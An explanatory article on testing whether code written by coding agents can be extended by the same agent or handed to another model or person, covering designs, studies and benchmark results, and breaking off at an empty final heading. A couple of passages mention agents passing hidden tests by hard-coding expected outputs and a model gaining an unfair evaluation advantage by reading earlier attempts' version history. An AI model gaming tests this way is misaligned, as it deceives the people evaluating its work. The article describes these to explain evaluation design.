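# Testing whether agent-written code can be maintained: the same agent continues, or someone else takes over

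## What the two designs measure

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it has finished a task. Much of the code that agents write stays in use, and eventually someone has to change it. Suppose an agent running on model A writes a small program that reads a folder of receipts and prints the month's spending by category. A month later, the program's owner starts travelling for work and wants it to handle a second currency. The owner can ask model A for the feature in a new session, or give the files to model B or to a colleague who knows the programming language.

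If model A adds the second currency and everything still works, the owner learns that the program can grow as long as model A is available to do the work. This is useful because many owners will go back to the same tool, and the test requires only another run. But it does not show whether anyone else could have added the feature. If model B or the colleague adds it, then at least one reader who did not write the program could follow it well enough to extend it. A failure by model B is harder to interpret, because the program may be hard to follow or model B may be too weak to add a second currency to any program.

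Researchers use both designs to test whether agent-written code is maintainable. In self-maintenance, the model that wrote the code also changes it later, while in a handoff a different model or a person does.

### Maintainable by whom

Kazman, Bianco and colleagues (2020), in *Maintainability*, a technical report from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, start from ISO 25010, an international standard for software quality, which defines maintainability as how effectively and efficiently "the intended maintainers" can modify a product. They measure it as the amount of work needed to modify, test and maintain the software, and add that this measure may depend on who does the work and how skilled or knowledgeable that person is.

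The 2023 edition of the standard, whose wording arc42 reproduces on its software quality site, permits two readings of maintainability. It may be an inherent capability of the product, or it may be the quality that maintainers experience when they work on it. If it belongs to the product, the maintainer is a means of measuring it, and any competent maintainer should rank a set of programs in roughly the same order. If it is something maintainers experience, the receipt program can be maintainable for model A but not for the colleague, without contradiction.

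Neither reading has a unit of measurement. Kazman and colleagues illustrate this with the strength of a material, which an engineer can define as the force that breaks it, its resistance to penetration, or the hours it lasts in a particular use. These are all valid definitions of strength, but they can give different results. Self-maintenance and handoff are likewise two procedures for measuring maintainability, and a program can do well on one and badly on the other.

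Sources also differ on what counts as maintenance. Kazman and colleagues exclude new requirements, which they class as upgrades, so the second currency would fall outside their definition. The 2023 wording of the standard includes adaptation to changed requirements, and studies of coding agents follow this wider usage. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) defines maintainability as how well people or agents can modify and extend code over time, and judges it by whether a later change succeeds. The older alternative is to compute a score from the text of the code, such as by counting the independent paths through each function. These scores are quick to compute, but they are proxies for the difficulty of a later change, which an evaluator can observe directly by having the change made.

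A related term is technical debt, the extra work that hastily written code creates later. The idea goes back to *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), which likens shipping first-draft code to borrowing. A little debt speeds up development, provided the programmers soon repay it with a rewrite. Cunningham also warned that too much unconsolidated code makes a program "unmasterable" and leads to "extreme specialization of programmers", so that only certain people can work on it.

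### Episodes and tests

Both kinds of evaluation consist of episodes, which are sequences of at least two tasks where each later task starts from the code the earlier ones left. The author is whoever wrote that code, and the maintainer is whoever must change it. The starting code is the repository (the project's folder of files, usually with its history of changes) as the maintainer receives it. In the receipt example, model A is the author, the request for a second currency is the follow-on task, and the maintainer is whichever model or person takes on that request.

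A model works through a harness, the software that passes it instructions, carries out its commands, such as opening a file, and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an evaluation of an agent is always an evaluation of "the harness and the model working together". If the owner moves from model A in one harness to model B in another during a handoff, a difference in the result could come from either the model or the harness.

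Tests determine whether the maintainer has succeeded. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program and checks the outcome. Benchmark builders sort tests using a reference solution, usually the change that the project's developers made. A fail-to-pass test fails on the repository before that change (S₀) and passes on the repository after it (S₁), so it checks for the new behaviour. A pass-to-pass test passes on both, so it checks that existing behaviour still works. For the receipt program, a fail-to-pass test might feed in a receipt in Swiss francs and check the converted total, while a pass-to-pass test might check that a month of receipts in the old currency still adds up as before. The maintainer resolves the task if the required tests of both kinds pass at the end, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved.

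Evaluators usually hide these tests from the agent, because an agent that can read a test can write code that satisfies that test and little else, in the crudest case by returning the expected number. Anthropic advises evaluators to build tasks and graders so that passing requires actually solving the problem. Hiding the tests also keeps the author from preparing for the follow-on task in an episode. An author who saw the currency tests while writing the first version would build currencies into it. When the tests are hidden, the instruction must state every behaviour they check, or the agent fails for lack of information. An agent that cannot run the tests of earlier tasks may also break old behaviour without noticing.

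Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, describe an agent that repeated its own mistake in a later task. The agent had to add a helper to a Python library so that it could read a file comparison from a string of text. The helper split the string into lines but lost the line endings. Hidden tests failed because of this, but nobody told the agent. When the next task called for similar behaviour elsewhere in the library, the agent reused its line-splitting code and failed again for the same reason. Pan and colleagues call this an inherited test failure, meaning that a test of an earlier task already fails in the starting code. They distinguish it from code debt, which makes code harder to build on even if it has passed every test so far.

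Another of their cases comes closer to code debt. The task was to make a scheduling library run under Python 3, which had dropped a function name the library used. The developers defined the old name once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places the task exercised. Both versions passed their own tests and those of the next task. Later commits from the project's history then added code that relied on the old name, and the agent's version crashed during an unrelated task. The comparison is arguably unfair to the agent, because the developers who wrote the later code knew their own fix was in place. Even so, no earlier test had revealed the difference between the two versions.

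### What "the same agent" means

A person who returns to a program after a month remembers much about it, such as why the refunds sit in a separate list and which approach failed on the first afternoon, but a model in a new session does not. In most self-maintenance studies, "the same agent" has the same harness and the same weights (the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model responds), but it works in a new session. Pan and colleagues run each task in a fresh session and carry forward only the repository. Model A therefore reads its own receipt program much as a stranger would, except that it has the same inclinations as the model that wrote it.

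When an agent continues its own work, its coding habits are the one advantage that an evaluator cannot remove. Models learn from different data, and their developers tune them toward different goals, so they prefer different names, structures and idioms. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) calls a model's own output native code and another model's output foreign code, and calls changing them self-editing and cross-editing respectively. Shared habits might help a maintainer guess where the author put something. They might also hurt, since a model that overlooked a case when writing the code may well overlook it again when extending it.

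Remembered context is a different kind of help. During the first session, the model's context included the owner's requests, the output of every command, and its own reasoning about designs it tried and dropped. All of this may still be available if the second task continues in that session, but a new session starts without it unless someone passes it on. Starting a new session is ordinary practice, and Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code states that every session begins with an empty context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time.

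Written notes survive from one session to the next. They include code comments, descriptions attached to each change, instruction files that people keep for the agent, and notes that the agent keeps for itself. Anthropic has used structured files to pass context between sessions, and *Handoff Debt* (2026) treats the predecessor's record of its work as separate from the repository it leaves. Unlike habits, notes can help any maintainer who receives them. If model A gets its old notes and model B gets only the code, the comparison mixes the effect of having the notes with the effect of having written the code. Information can also leak in ways that are hard to spot. In some of its internal evaluations, Anthropic noticed Claude gaining an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts.

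An agent may do well at maintaining its own code because of its habits, its memory of writing the code, or the notes it left. Starting every maintainer in a fresh session with the same files rules out memory and notes as explanations for a difference between maintainers, which leaves habits.

### Code that suits its author, and code that suits nobody

The main worry about self-maintenance is that it rewards idiosyncratic code, which its author can extend but other competent maintainers find harder to extend. Suppose model A stores each receipt as an unlabelled row of five values and packs the category and a refund marker into a single number. A new session of model A sees the arithmetic that unpacks the number, recognises an encoding it would have used, and adds the currency. Model B and the colleague misread the number and break the refunds.

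Suppose instead that model A copied the same rounding rule into six places. Whoever adds a currency must find all six. Model A has no memory of making the copies and misses two of them, as model B does. This code is hard for anyone to maintain, including model A, so self-maintenance detects the problem through a drop in model A's own resolve rate. But an evaluator who looked only at self-maintenance would miss idiosyncratic code and give it full marks.

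To be testable, the worry has to be stated as a comparison, that model A outperforms other maintainers by a wider margin on its own code than on code from elsewhere. Suppose model A resolves eight of ten follow-on tasks on its own programs and model B resolves five of them. If the scores are the same on versions of those programs written by people, model A is the stronger maintainer and its code is not unusually hard for others. If model B instead resolves eight on the human versions, its trouble is specific to model A's code, which gives the worry some support. If instead both models resolve only three on model A's programs but eight on the human versions, model A's code is hard for both of them to maintain. Code can also have both problems, being hard for its author to maintain and harder still for everyone else. Own-code advantage is how much better a maintainer does on its own code than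 on others' code, after allowing for how good each author and each maintainer is in general.

### The grid of authors and maintainers

The possible pairings form a grid. Each cell below holds the question that an evaluator can answer by running that pairing.

| Author of the starting code | A person maintains it | Model A maintains it | Model B maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Can people extend code that people wrote? | How good is model A on ordinary human code? | How good is model B on ordinary human code? |
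| Model A | Can people take over model A's code? | Can model A extend its own code? | Can model B take over model A's code? |
| Model B | Can people take over model B's code? | Can model A take over model B's code? | Can model B extend its own code? |

Results in the same column come from one maintainer working on different code, so differences in general skill between maintainers don't affect the comparison. Comparing results along a row shows which maintainers cope best with the same code, though a stronger maintainer will tend to look better on every row. Both comparisons assume that the programs do the same thing and that the maintainers face the same request and tests.

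Patel and colleagues label each pairing of who wrote the code and who extends it with two letters, author first, using H for human and A for agent. They compare HA with AA by having the same agent extend a person's code and then an agent's. They leave out AH, in which a person takes over an agent's code, because it would require recruiting many developers. Pan and colleagues likewise compare developers' code with an agent's own, and do not study agents that build on another agent's work. These designs can show that agent code is a worse starting point than human code for the agent that wrote it, but not whether a different agent or a person would have done even worse with it.

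Patel and colleagues fill the top-left cell, where a person maintains code written by a person, with the change that the project's developers actually made. Benchmark builders generally keep a task only if that change passes the tests, so a perfect score in this cell shows that the task is possible. It doesn't estimate how often a developer given the same request without preparation would complete it. The cell can also represent either self-maintenance or a handoff, because the person making the change may be the programmer who wrote the code or a colleague who has never seen it. A programmer who returns to old work brings real memories of it as well as habits.

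Testing whether a model's code is idiosyncratic requires at least two authors and two maintainers, for instance models A and B each working on both models' programs. The results would cover only those two models. If they have similar training, they may find each other's code easy while a human colleague finds both programs baffling, and only including human maintainers in the test would reveal this.

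## Deciding who the maintainer should be

A follow-on task represents future work on the code, and an evaluator has to decide who will do that work. The owner of the receipt program may go back to model A next week, use whatever model has replaced it in a year, or stop using agents and ask the colleague.

### Who might change the code next

If the model that wrote the code will also maintain it, a self-maintenance test matches real use almost exactly. Model A starts a new session in the same harness, with the repository unchanged since its last session. The evaluator should still record the model's dated version, because the provider may update the model between sessions. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 people who build coding agents. It uses the phrase "change nothing, change everything" for cases where a provider's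 update changes an agent's behavior although its team has altered none of the code or prompts.

If a successor to model A will maintain the code, the test should use two models from the same family. Because the successor does not exist yet, the evaluator can have an older version write the code and the current version maintain it. The newer model will often be more capable, so the evaluator also needs its results on code from other sources for comparison.

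Switching to another company's model often means switching harnesses too. An evaluator who wants to predict what a team will experience when it switches should change both. To find out whether the code is idiosyncratic, it is better to change only the model.

A developer using an agent is harder to classify as the same maintainer or a new one. The agent does most of the reading and editing, while the developer decides what to ask for and whether to accept the result. If the agent runs on the model that wrote the code, this is close to self-maintenance under supervision. If it runs on a different model, it is close to a handoff between models. Testing the developer's part requires human participants, and some experiments have had people extend agent-assisted code. To test maintenance by a developer working alone, the evaluator gives the code to a person without AI tools.

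### Who does the maintenance now

Public repositories give some idea of how common these situations are. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares 508 files created by coding agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. The study followed every later commit (a recorded change) to these files until the end of January 2026. People made 83% of the 1,543 commits that changed the agents' files, and agents made 17%. Agents made 7% of the commits that changed the human-created files.

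The agents' files also changed less. In the first month they received about half as many commits as the human files, though the gap narrowed from the fourth month on. This could be a sign of good code, but Sawada and colleagues warn that developers may be avoiding files they find hard to understand, or that some of the files may see little use. Commit counts are not enough to distinguish these explanations. An evaluator can do so with an experiment, by assigning the change instead of waiting for someone to attempt it.

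The 83% attributed to people mixes developers working alone with developers using agents, in unknown proportions. Sawada and colleagues recognised agents by the account name on the commit, so a change that an agent wrote but a developer committed counts as human work. They left out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because its commits do not carry its name.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. It covers pull requests (proposed sets of changes) that agents opened and projects accepted, with 263 confirmed cases in which a later pull request fixed the earlier one within 30 days. The same agent supplied 70% of these fixes, people 27%, and a different agent 3%.

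*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) partly reconciles the two results. Across 215 repositories, people made 88% of the 2,070 commits that modified agent code, or 84% when the count included agents credited as co-authors. Agents remained a minority whether the researchers counted lines, commits or pull requests, and over a week, a month or the whole period. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' figure is probably higher because they counted only confirmed fixes, not all later work.

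When an agent did change agent-written code, it was nearly always the agent that had written it. Devin, an agent designed to work autonomously, was often finishing earlier work when it changed its own code. Of 20 such changes that Rahman and colleagues sampled, 14 continued the original task or a series of similar tasks.

So self-maintenance resembles some of the work in the first weeks, while a handoff to a person, with or without an agent, resembles most of the rest. Handoffs between rival agents seem rare. But "the same agent" in these studies means the same product, whose underlying model may have changed since it wrote the code. The code also comes from 2025 agents, and practice has changed since then. Lyu and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude Code was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase by May 2026.

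### The case for self-maintenance

If an agent will make every change to a codebase, there is little reason to test whether anyone else could maintain it. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI product for which Codex wrote every line, including the tests and documentation. Work began in an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later, it held about a million lines, and a team that grew from three engineers to seven had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

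The engineers worked by prompting Codex and could review its code, but did not have to. They optimised the repository "first for Codex's legibility". Mostly this meant putting the information Codex needed into files it could open, because it could not read decisions the team had made in chat threads. The code did not always suit human taste, which Lopopolo accepts as long as the code is correct, maintainable and "legible to future agent runs".

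Work was slow at first because Codex lacked tools and building blocks. In the Latent Space interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo said the first month and a half was ten times slower than working by hand. The team also tried putting all its guidance into one large instruction file, which crowded out the task, went stale and was hard to check. Codex copied the patterns it found in the repository, including the poor ones, so flaws spread. For a while, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop".

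The team cut the instruction file to about 100 lines that point to a structured folder of documentation, and had an agent look for pages that no longer matched the code. They divided each part of the product into fixed layers, with rules about which layer may depend on which. Linters, programs that check code against rules without running it, rejected any violation with a message containing repair instructions for Codex. To replace the Friday clean-ups, the team wrote down "golden principles", such as using shared utilities instead of writing new helpers. Codex now scans for violations of these principles in the background and proposes small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

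On this view, code that only agents can follow may be acceptable, and effort spent making it readable for people is wasted. *Beyond Human-Readable* (2026) argues that naming conventions, design patterns and project structures developed around human limits, such as a working memory of about seven items, and that the aim changes once the main reader is a machine. Robert C. Martin, author of *Clean Code*, announced in July 2026 that his strategy was to read none of the agents' code and instead surround the agents with tests, quality metrics and other constraints. In *Releasing AI-generated software*, Seemann (2026) quotes the announcement, adds that Martin has since backed away from using such constraints, and concedes that reading code was never a foolproof way to find mistakes. I agree with that concession, but most of these constraints check what a program does today, not how hard the next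 change will be.

OpenAI's project is good evidence that agents can keep a large program growing for five months, though Lopopolo admits to not knowing how its architecture will hold up over years. In *Harness Engineering* (2026), Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, notes that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code, and finds no verification of the product's functionality and behaviour. The second criticism is a little harsh, since Lopopolo does describe Codex reproducing a bug in the running application and recording a video of the repair. Böckeler also doubts that applying the same method to older, less uniform codebases would be worth the effort, and Lopopolo agrees that the method suited a repository started from scratch.

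The maintainer also wasn't really a single model. Lopopolo told Latent Space that the project had used every version from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and that the team "had to adapt the code base" as the models changed. GPT-5.3, for example, tended not to wait for slow commands to finish, so the engineers reworked the build system until it ran in under a minute. The project was in effect a series of handoffs from one model to the next, with people adapting the code to make them easier. That is encouraging for a team that expects to stay with one company's models, but Lopopolo reports no attempt to give the repository to a rival company's model or to a developer without an agent.

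The team's remedies also suggest that much of what makes code legible to agents makes it legible to people. Fixed layers, consistent names and a short guide to the documentation would help a new employee too. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared cleaner and messier versions of the same code, using six pairs and 33 tasks. Cleanliness made no difference to whether the agent finished, but the agent reopened files it had already edited about a third less often in the cleaner versions. Six pairs is a small sample, but if agents and people mostly have trouble with the same things, a team gains little from code that only agents can follow.

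### The case for a handoff

Companies retire their models, so a program that stays in use longer than the model that wrote it will need another maintainer, even if every change still goes through an agent. GPT-5 generated the first files in Lopopolo's repository. OpenAI will shut it down in its standard API (the interface through which other software uses a model) on 11 December 2026, less than sixteen months after the first commit. GPT-5.3-Codex will follow on 1 April 2027. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for its general models and three for specialised ones such as the Codex variants.

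Teams also mix models by choice. One person Lyu and colleagues interviewed said that a smaller model may work better for a specific task until an updated model overtakes it a few days later. But a different agent supplied only 3% of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues confirmed, so the evidence supports testing with successors more strongly than testing with rivals.

People remain answerable for the code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research showing that the terms of service of coding agents consistently make the user legally responsible for what the agent generates. If the receipt program miscounts a refund, its owner has to answer for it, but that alone doesn't require reading the code, because checking the totals may be enough. The owner has to read the code when the agent cannot repair the fault, which means taking over a problem that was too hard for the agent. Lopopolo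 told Latent Space that the most difficult restructurings still took the most human attention. Lopopolo had also often lost track of the state of the code, and once didn't know that someone had replaced the tool Codex used to operate the product. Testing a human takeover only on average tasks will probably make it look easier than it would be.

Lyu and colleagues call the result comprehension debt, which a team takes on when it knowingly accepts code that its developers cannot yet explain, change and maintain safely. Their interviewees came from 12 organisations, mostly large technology companies. One said that a week's changes used to run to a few hundred lines and now reach 10,000 or 20,000, so people have started to give up reading them. Another described letting the code run and moving on, then finding when refactoring it later that "you have no way to begin". An interviewee who felt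 there was no choice but to carry on said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code." These accounts show that people accept code they do not understand, but not how often they regret it.

Some of the problems would also occur when an agent maintains its own code. An interviewee complained that agents keep adding conditions to large blocks of code and avoid reorganising them, even when the agents wrote those blocks themselves.

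Some developers deal with comprehension debt by giving bugs back to the agent and rerunning the tests, in effect a policy of self-maintenance. Lyu and colleagues also surveyed 80 people who build coding agents, and only 54% rated this practice effective, the lowest figure among the twelve practices surveyed. More, 67%, favoured keeping the specification and tests and regenerating the program when necessary. A team that worked this way would need neither test design, because nobody would extend the old code.

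### When self-maintenance is enough

Testing self-maintenance alone would be enough under three conditions. The model, or a successor that copes with the code at least as well, would have to remain available for as long as the program is in use. It would have to make every change, including urgent repairs and changes it fails at first. Whoever is responsible for the program would also have to be able to judge the program by its behaviour. The receipt program comes close to meeting these conditions, since its owner can check the totals and start again if model A gets stuck, but a payroll system that a company expects to run for ten years does not.

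Self-maintenance could also substitute for a handoff if models had a negligible advantage on their own code, because a model's success with its own code would then predict how other equally capable maintainers would do. Experiments in which models edit each other's code can help test this, but the result would also have to hold for human maintainers. Without such evidence, the evaluator should choose the kind of maintainer the code will have in deployment.

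| Who will change the code | Design that imitates it | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, within weeks | Self-maintenance in a fresh session | The model's dated version |
| A successor version | Handoff from an older version to the current one | The newer model's greater skill |
| Another company's model | Handoff to a different model | Whether the harness changes too |
| A developer using an agent | Handoff to a person who may use an agent | Which model the agent runs on |
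| A developer working alone | Handoff to a person without AI tools | Whether the tasks include ones that agents fail |

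## Running an episode in which the agent extends its own code

The simplest self-maintenance test starts from an empty folder, so the agent only ever has to change code it wrote itself. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) wrote the 36 programming problems in *SlopCodeBench* by hand for this purpose and divided each into three to eight checkpoints, 196 in all. Each problem is an episode, and each checkpoint is a task within it.

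### From an empty folder to the last checkpoint

An evaluator runs a problem as follows.

1. The agent receives an empty folder and the specification for the first checkpoint, with an instruction to implement it completely and keep a list of the libraries it uses.
2. It works until it considers the job finished. It has two hours, with no limit on steps or spending.
3. The evaluator runs hidden tests on the result and computes two measures of code quality. The agent learns neither outcome.
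4. The evaluator starts a clean container (an isolated environment with its own files and software) in which only the working folder survives. The earlier conversation, the command history and any installed packages are gone.
5. The agent receives the next specification and extends what it finds in the folder. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the last checkpoint.

The code after checkpoint i is yᵢ = π(xᵢ, yᵢ₋₁), where π is the agent, xᵢ is the new specification and y₀ is the empty folder. The formula does not include the agent's earlier reasoning.

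The specifications cover only what a user could observe, which is the command to type or the web address to call and the output that should come back. They don't prescribe any functions, classes or modules. The tests also run the program from outside, using the same commands or addresses. If a test called a function inside the program, the specification would have to name that function, and the agent would learn from the name how someone else thought the program should be divided.

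The hidden tests come in four groups. Core tests check behaviour that the specification states or shows in an example, and error tests check the response to failures such as bad input. Functionality tests check correctness more exhaustively. Regression tests are all the tests from earlier checkpoints. The agent strictly solves a checkpoint only if its code passes every test, so one mistake at the second checkpoint can prevent it from strictly solving any later checkpoint in the episode. Orlanski and colleagues therefore also report an isolated solve rate, which leaves out the regression tests, and a core solve rate, which counts only the core tests.

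Most models ran in their own developer's harness. The choice of harness can greatly affect the results. The model GLM 5.1 passed the core tests at 40.3% of checkpoints in the Claude Code harness and at 20.4% in OpenCode.

In the problem code_search, the agent builds a command-line tool that searches a folder of source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool searches only Python files, for exact text or regular expressions (a notation for patterns in text). It prints one line per match, with the rule, the file and the position. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++. The third adds searches by structure, in which a placeholder such as $X stands for any single piece of code. If the same placeholder appears more than once in a pattern, it must match the same text each time. The fourth checkpoint adds more selection rules and automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java.

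An agent that hard-codes Python throughout the first version has no extra work at the first checkpoint, but it has to rework that code for the second checkpoint and again for the fifth. If it had put each language behind a common interface, it would only have to add code. Orlanski and colleagues show one solution in which a single function had grown to 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint and held most of the program's branches.

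If the evaluator replaced the agent's code after the first checkpoint with a reference solution that already had the common interface, JavaScript and C++ would be easy to add. An agent that had hard-coded Python would then do as well as one that had planned ahead. The second score would reflect how well an agent extends somebody else's good code, but the episode is meant to measure the effect of the agent's own first decision. Resetting the code between tasks is still a sensible way to check whether each task is feasible by itself.

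### Erosion and verbosity

Two programs can pass the same tests while one of them is a mess. Orlanski and colleagues therefore compute two scores from the text of the code after every checkpoint. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. Each function f first receives a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

CC is cyclomatic complexity, roughly one plus the number of decision points such as conditions and loops, and SLOC is the number of source lines. Taking the square root of the length keeps long but simple functions from dominating. Erosion is then a ratio:

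Erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) ÷ (total mass of all functions)

Suppose the receipt program has three functions after model A adds the second currency.

| Function | CC | Source lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the receipts | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Print the table | 3 | 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Add up the month | 12 | 25 | 12 × 5 = 60 |

Only the third function exceeds the cutoff, so erosion is 60 ÷ 85, or about 0.71. If model A had moved the currency conversion into a helper, leaving both functions at a complexity of 10 or less, erosion would be zero. In a program this small, the score is also very sensitive to the cutoff. If the third function had a complexity of 10 instead of 12, erosion would be zero, but one more condition would raise its complexity to 11 and erosion to 55 ÷ 80, or about 0.69. These jumps are smaller in larger programs, where mass is spread over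 more functions.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are either wasteful or duplicated:

Verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code) ÷ (all lines of code)

Verbosity is the share of lines that match a wasteful pattern or are duplicates, and a line that is both counts once. If 20 lines in a 100-line program match a wasteful pattern, 15 are duplicates and 5 are both, verbosity is 0.30. Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 rules to find the wasteful patterns, based on agent code they had seen, established good practice and complaints on social media.

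### How far agents get

None of the 15 models in the 2026 paper solved a whole problem. The best, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, strictly solved 14.8% of the checkpoints. Across all models, the core solve rate fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the average cost of a checkpoint rose by a factor of 2.2.

Newer models have improved on this only slightly. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped fund the benchmark, publishes a leaderboard on its *SlopCode Bench* page, which listed 34 runs in November 2026. The table shows some of these runs alongside two results from the paper.

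| Model and effort setting | Date of score | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 2026 paper | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GPT 5.5, high | 2026 paper | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | November 2026 | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | November 2026 | 15.3% | 25.5% | 67.9% | 0.79 | 0.39 |
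| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | November 2026 | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | November 2026 | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | November 2026 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.5% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The best strict rate rose from 29 checkpoints to 32. The gain is surprisingly small for models that improved so much elsewhere, and the strict criterion may be part of the reason. Agents have to infer some edge cases that the specification never states, and one wrong guess makes them fail that checkpoint and probably the ones after it. Orlanski and colleagues checked that every problem was solvable in principle and that the tests matched the specifications, but a low strict rate still reflects both wrong guesses about what was wanted and trouble extending old code.

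The quality scores show more clearly that agents' code gets worse as they extend it. Erosion rose in 77% of runs through a problem and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of 10 or more grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a main function of 38 lines with a complexity of 13. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had grown to 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own loop, and had repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options instead of writing a helper function. *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, a blog post about the benchmark, attributes this to a habit of copying and pasting code where a programmer would reorganise it.

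People's code also gets worse over time, so Orlanski and colleagues computed the same scores for 473 Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks. These repositories averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, while the agents' code averaged 0.68 and 0.44. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human repositories for which they could measure a trend. It rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' code.

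The difference in levels is large, and it holds for both small and famous repositories. The difference in speed is harder to interpret, because an early checkpoint can replace or add nearly as many lines as the program already has, while the same amount of work barely changes a framework with two million lines. The human repositories also weren't written to solve the 36 problems, and no group of programmers has worked through those problems under the same conditions. The gap in verbosity may be closing, since GPT-6 Astra's score of 0.16 is below the human average. However, there are 137 rules for wasteful code in the paper and 205 on the leaderboard page, so the score and the average may not be strictly comparable.

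Asking the agent for better code helps at first. Orlanski and colleagues tried one prompt that lists habits to avoid, such as deep nesting and functions that do everything, and another that makes the agent plan before it writes. With the first prompt, GPT 5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average. In most cases the code started out better but still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved over the episode with the first prompt.

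The cleaner code did not make later checkpoints easier to pass. GPT 5.5's strict rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, and the two prompts raised the cost of a checkpoint by 12.1% on average. Each prompt was run only once, so some of the fall in the strict rate may be due to chance. But if erosion were a major obstacle to the agent's own later work, removing more than half of it should have improved the strict rate at least a little.

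### Starting from a human project

In two other benchmarks, the agent's changes also carry forward, but it starts with a working project that people wrote. The agent has to deal with the consequences of every change it makes, although the people who started the project have already settled the overall structure. Orlanski and colleagues therefore go too far when they object that such an agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own early design decisions.

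*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 pairs of earlier and later versions from 68 Python projects. The two versions in a pair are on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. The agent starts from the earlier version and has up to 20 rounds to make it pass the later version's tests. In each round, an Architect reads the failing tests and writes at most five requirements in plain language, and a Programmer carries them out. Both may read the tests, but neither may run them.

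The same base model normally chooses the requirements and writes the code, so a low score can come from badly chosen requirements as well as from bad code. The requirements also depend on what still fails, so two models working on the same project may face different requirements by the second round.

Chen and colleagues first convert the number of passing tests after each round into a value a. It is 0 if the code passes as many tests as at the start and 1 if it passes as many as the later human version. It is −1 if the agent has broken every test that used to pass. EvoScore is a weighted average over the N rounds, where cᵢ is the code after round i:

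EvoScore = Σ γⁱ a(cᵢ) ÷ Σ γⁱ

All rounds count equally when the weight γ is 1, and later rounds count more when it is above 1. If one agent scores 0.6 in each of three rounds and another scores 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the first leads 0.60 to 0.57 with γ at 1. With γ at 2, the rounds have weights of 2, 4 and 8, and the second agent leads 0.71 to 0.60.

Chen and colleagues set γ to at least 1 to reward agents that give up early speed for a design that is easier to extend. But an agent may also start slowly because it met the hard requirements first, or because it misread the project and then recovered. As γ grows without limit, only the last round counts, so EvoScore measures how much of the job the agent finished. Among the 20 models tested, raising γ moved GPT, MiniMax and DeepSeek models down the rankings and Kimi, GLM and Qwen models up. Chen and colleagues conjecture that this reflects differences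 in how developers train their models, but the reordering does not show that the models that moved up wrote more maintainable code.

Their count of regressions (tests that used to pass and then fail) is easier to interpret. Most models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the projects, and only two Claude Opus models avoided them in more than half.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first published in March 2026 as EvoClaw, groups the commits of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of functionality, and identifies which milestones depend on which. A milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted all the milestones it depends on. Unlike in SlopCodeBench, the agent keeps its context from one task to the next, and the harness compresses that context when it grows too long. This saved work in the first half of a run, when agents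 needed up to 17% fewer steps than they did when given the same milestones separately.

The score for a milestone combines recall, the share of the required new tests that the agent makes pass, with precision, which falls as the agent breaks old tests. When Deng and colleagues ran each milestone separately, starting from the developers' own code, scores exceeded 80%, while the best continuous run, by Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38.03%. The best resolve rate in a continuous run was 13.37%, by Gemini 3 Pro. On the scikit-learn library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on separate milestones but 21.1% in a continuous run. These scores all date from the first half of 2026 and don't cover any models released since.

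### Why scores fall

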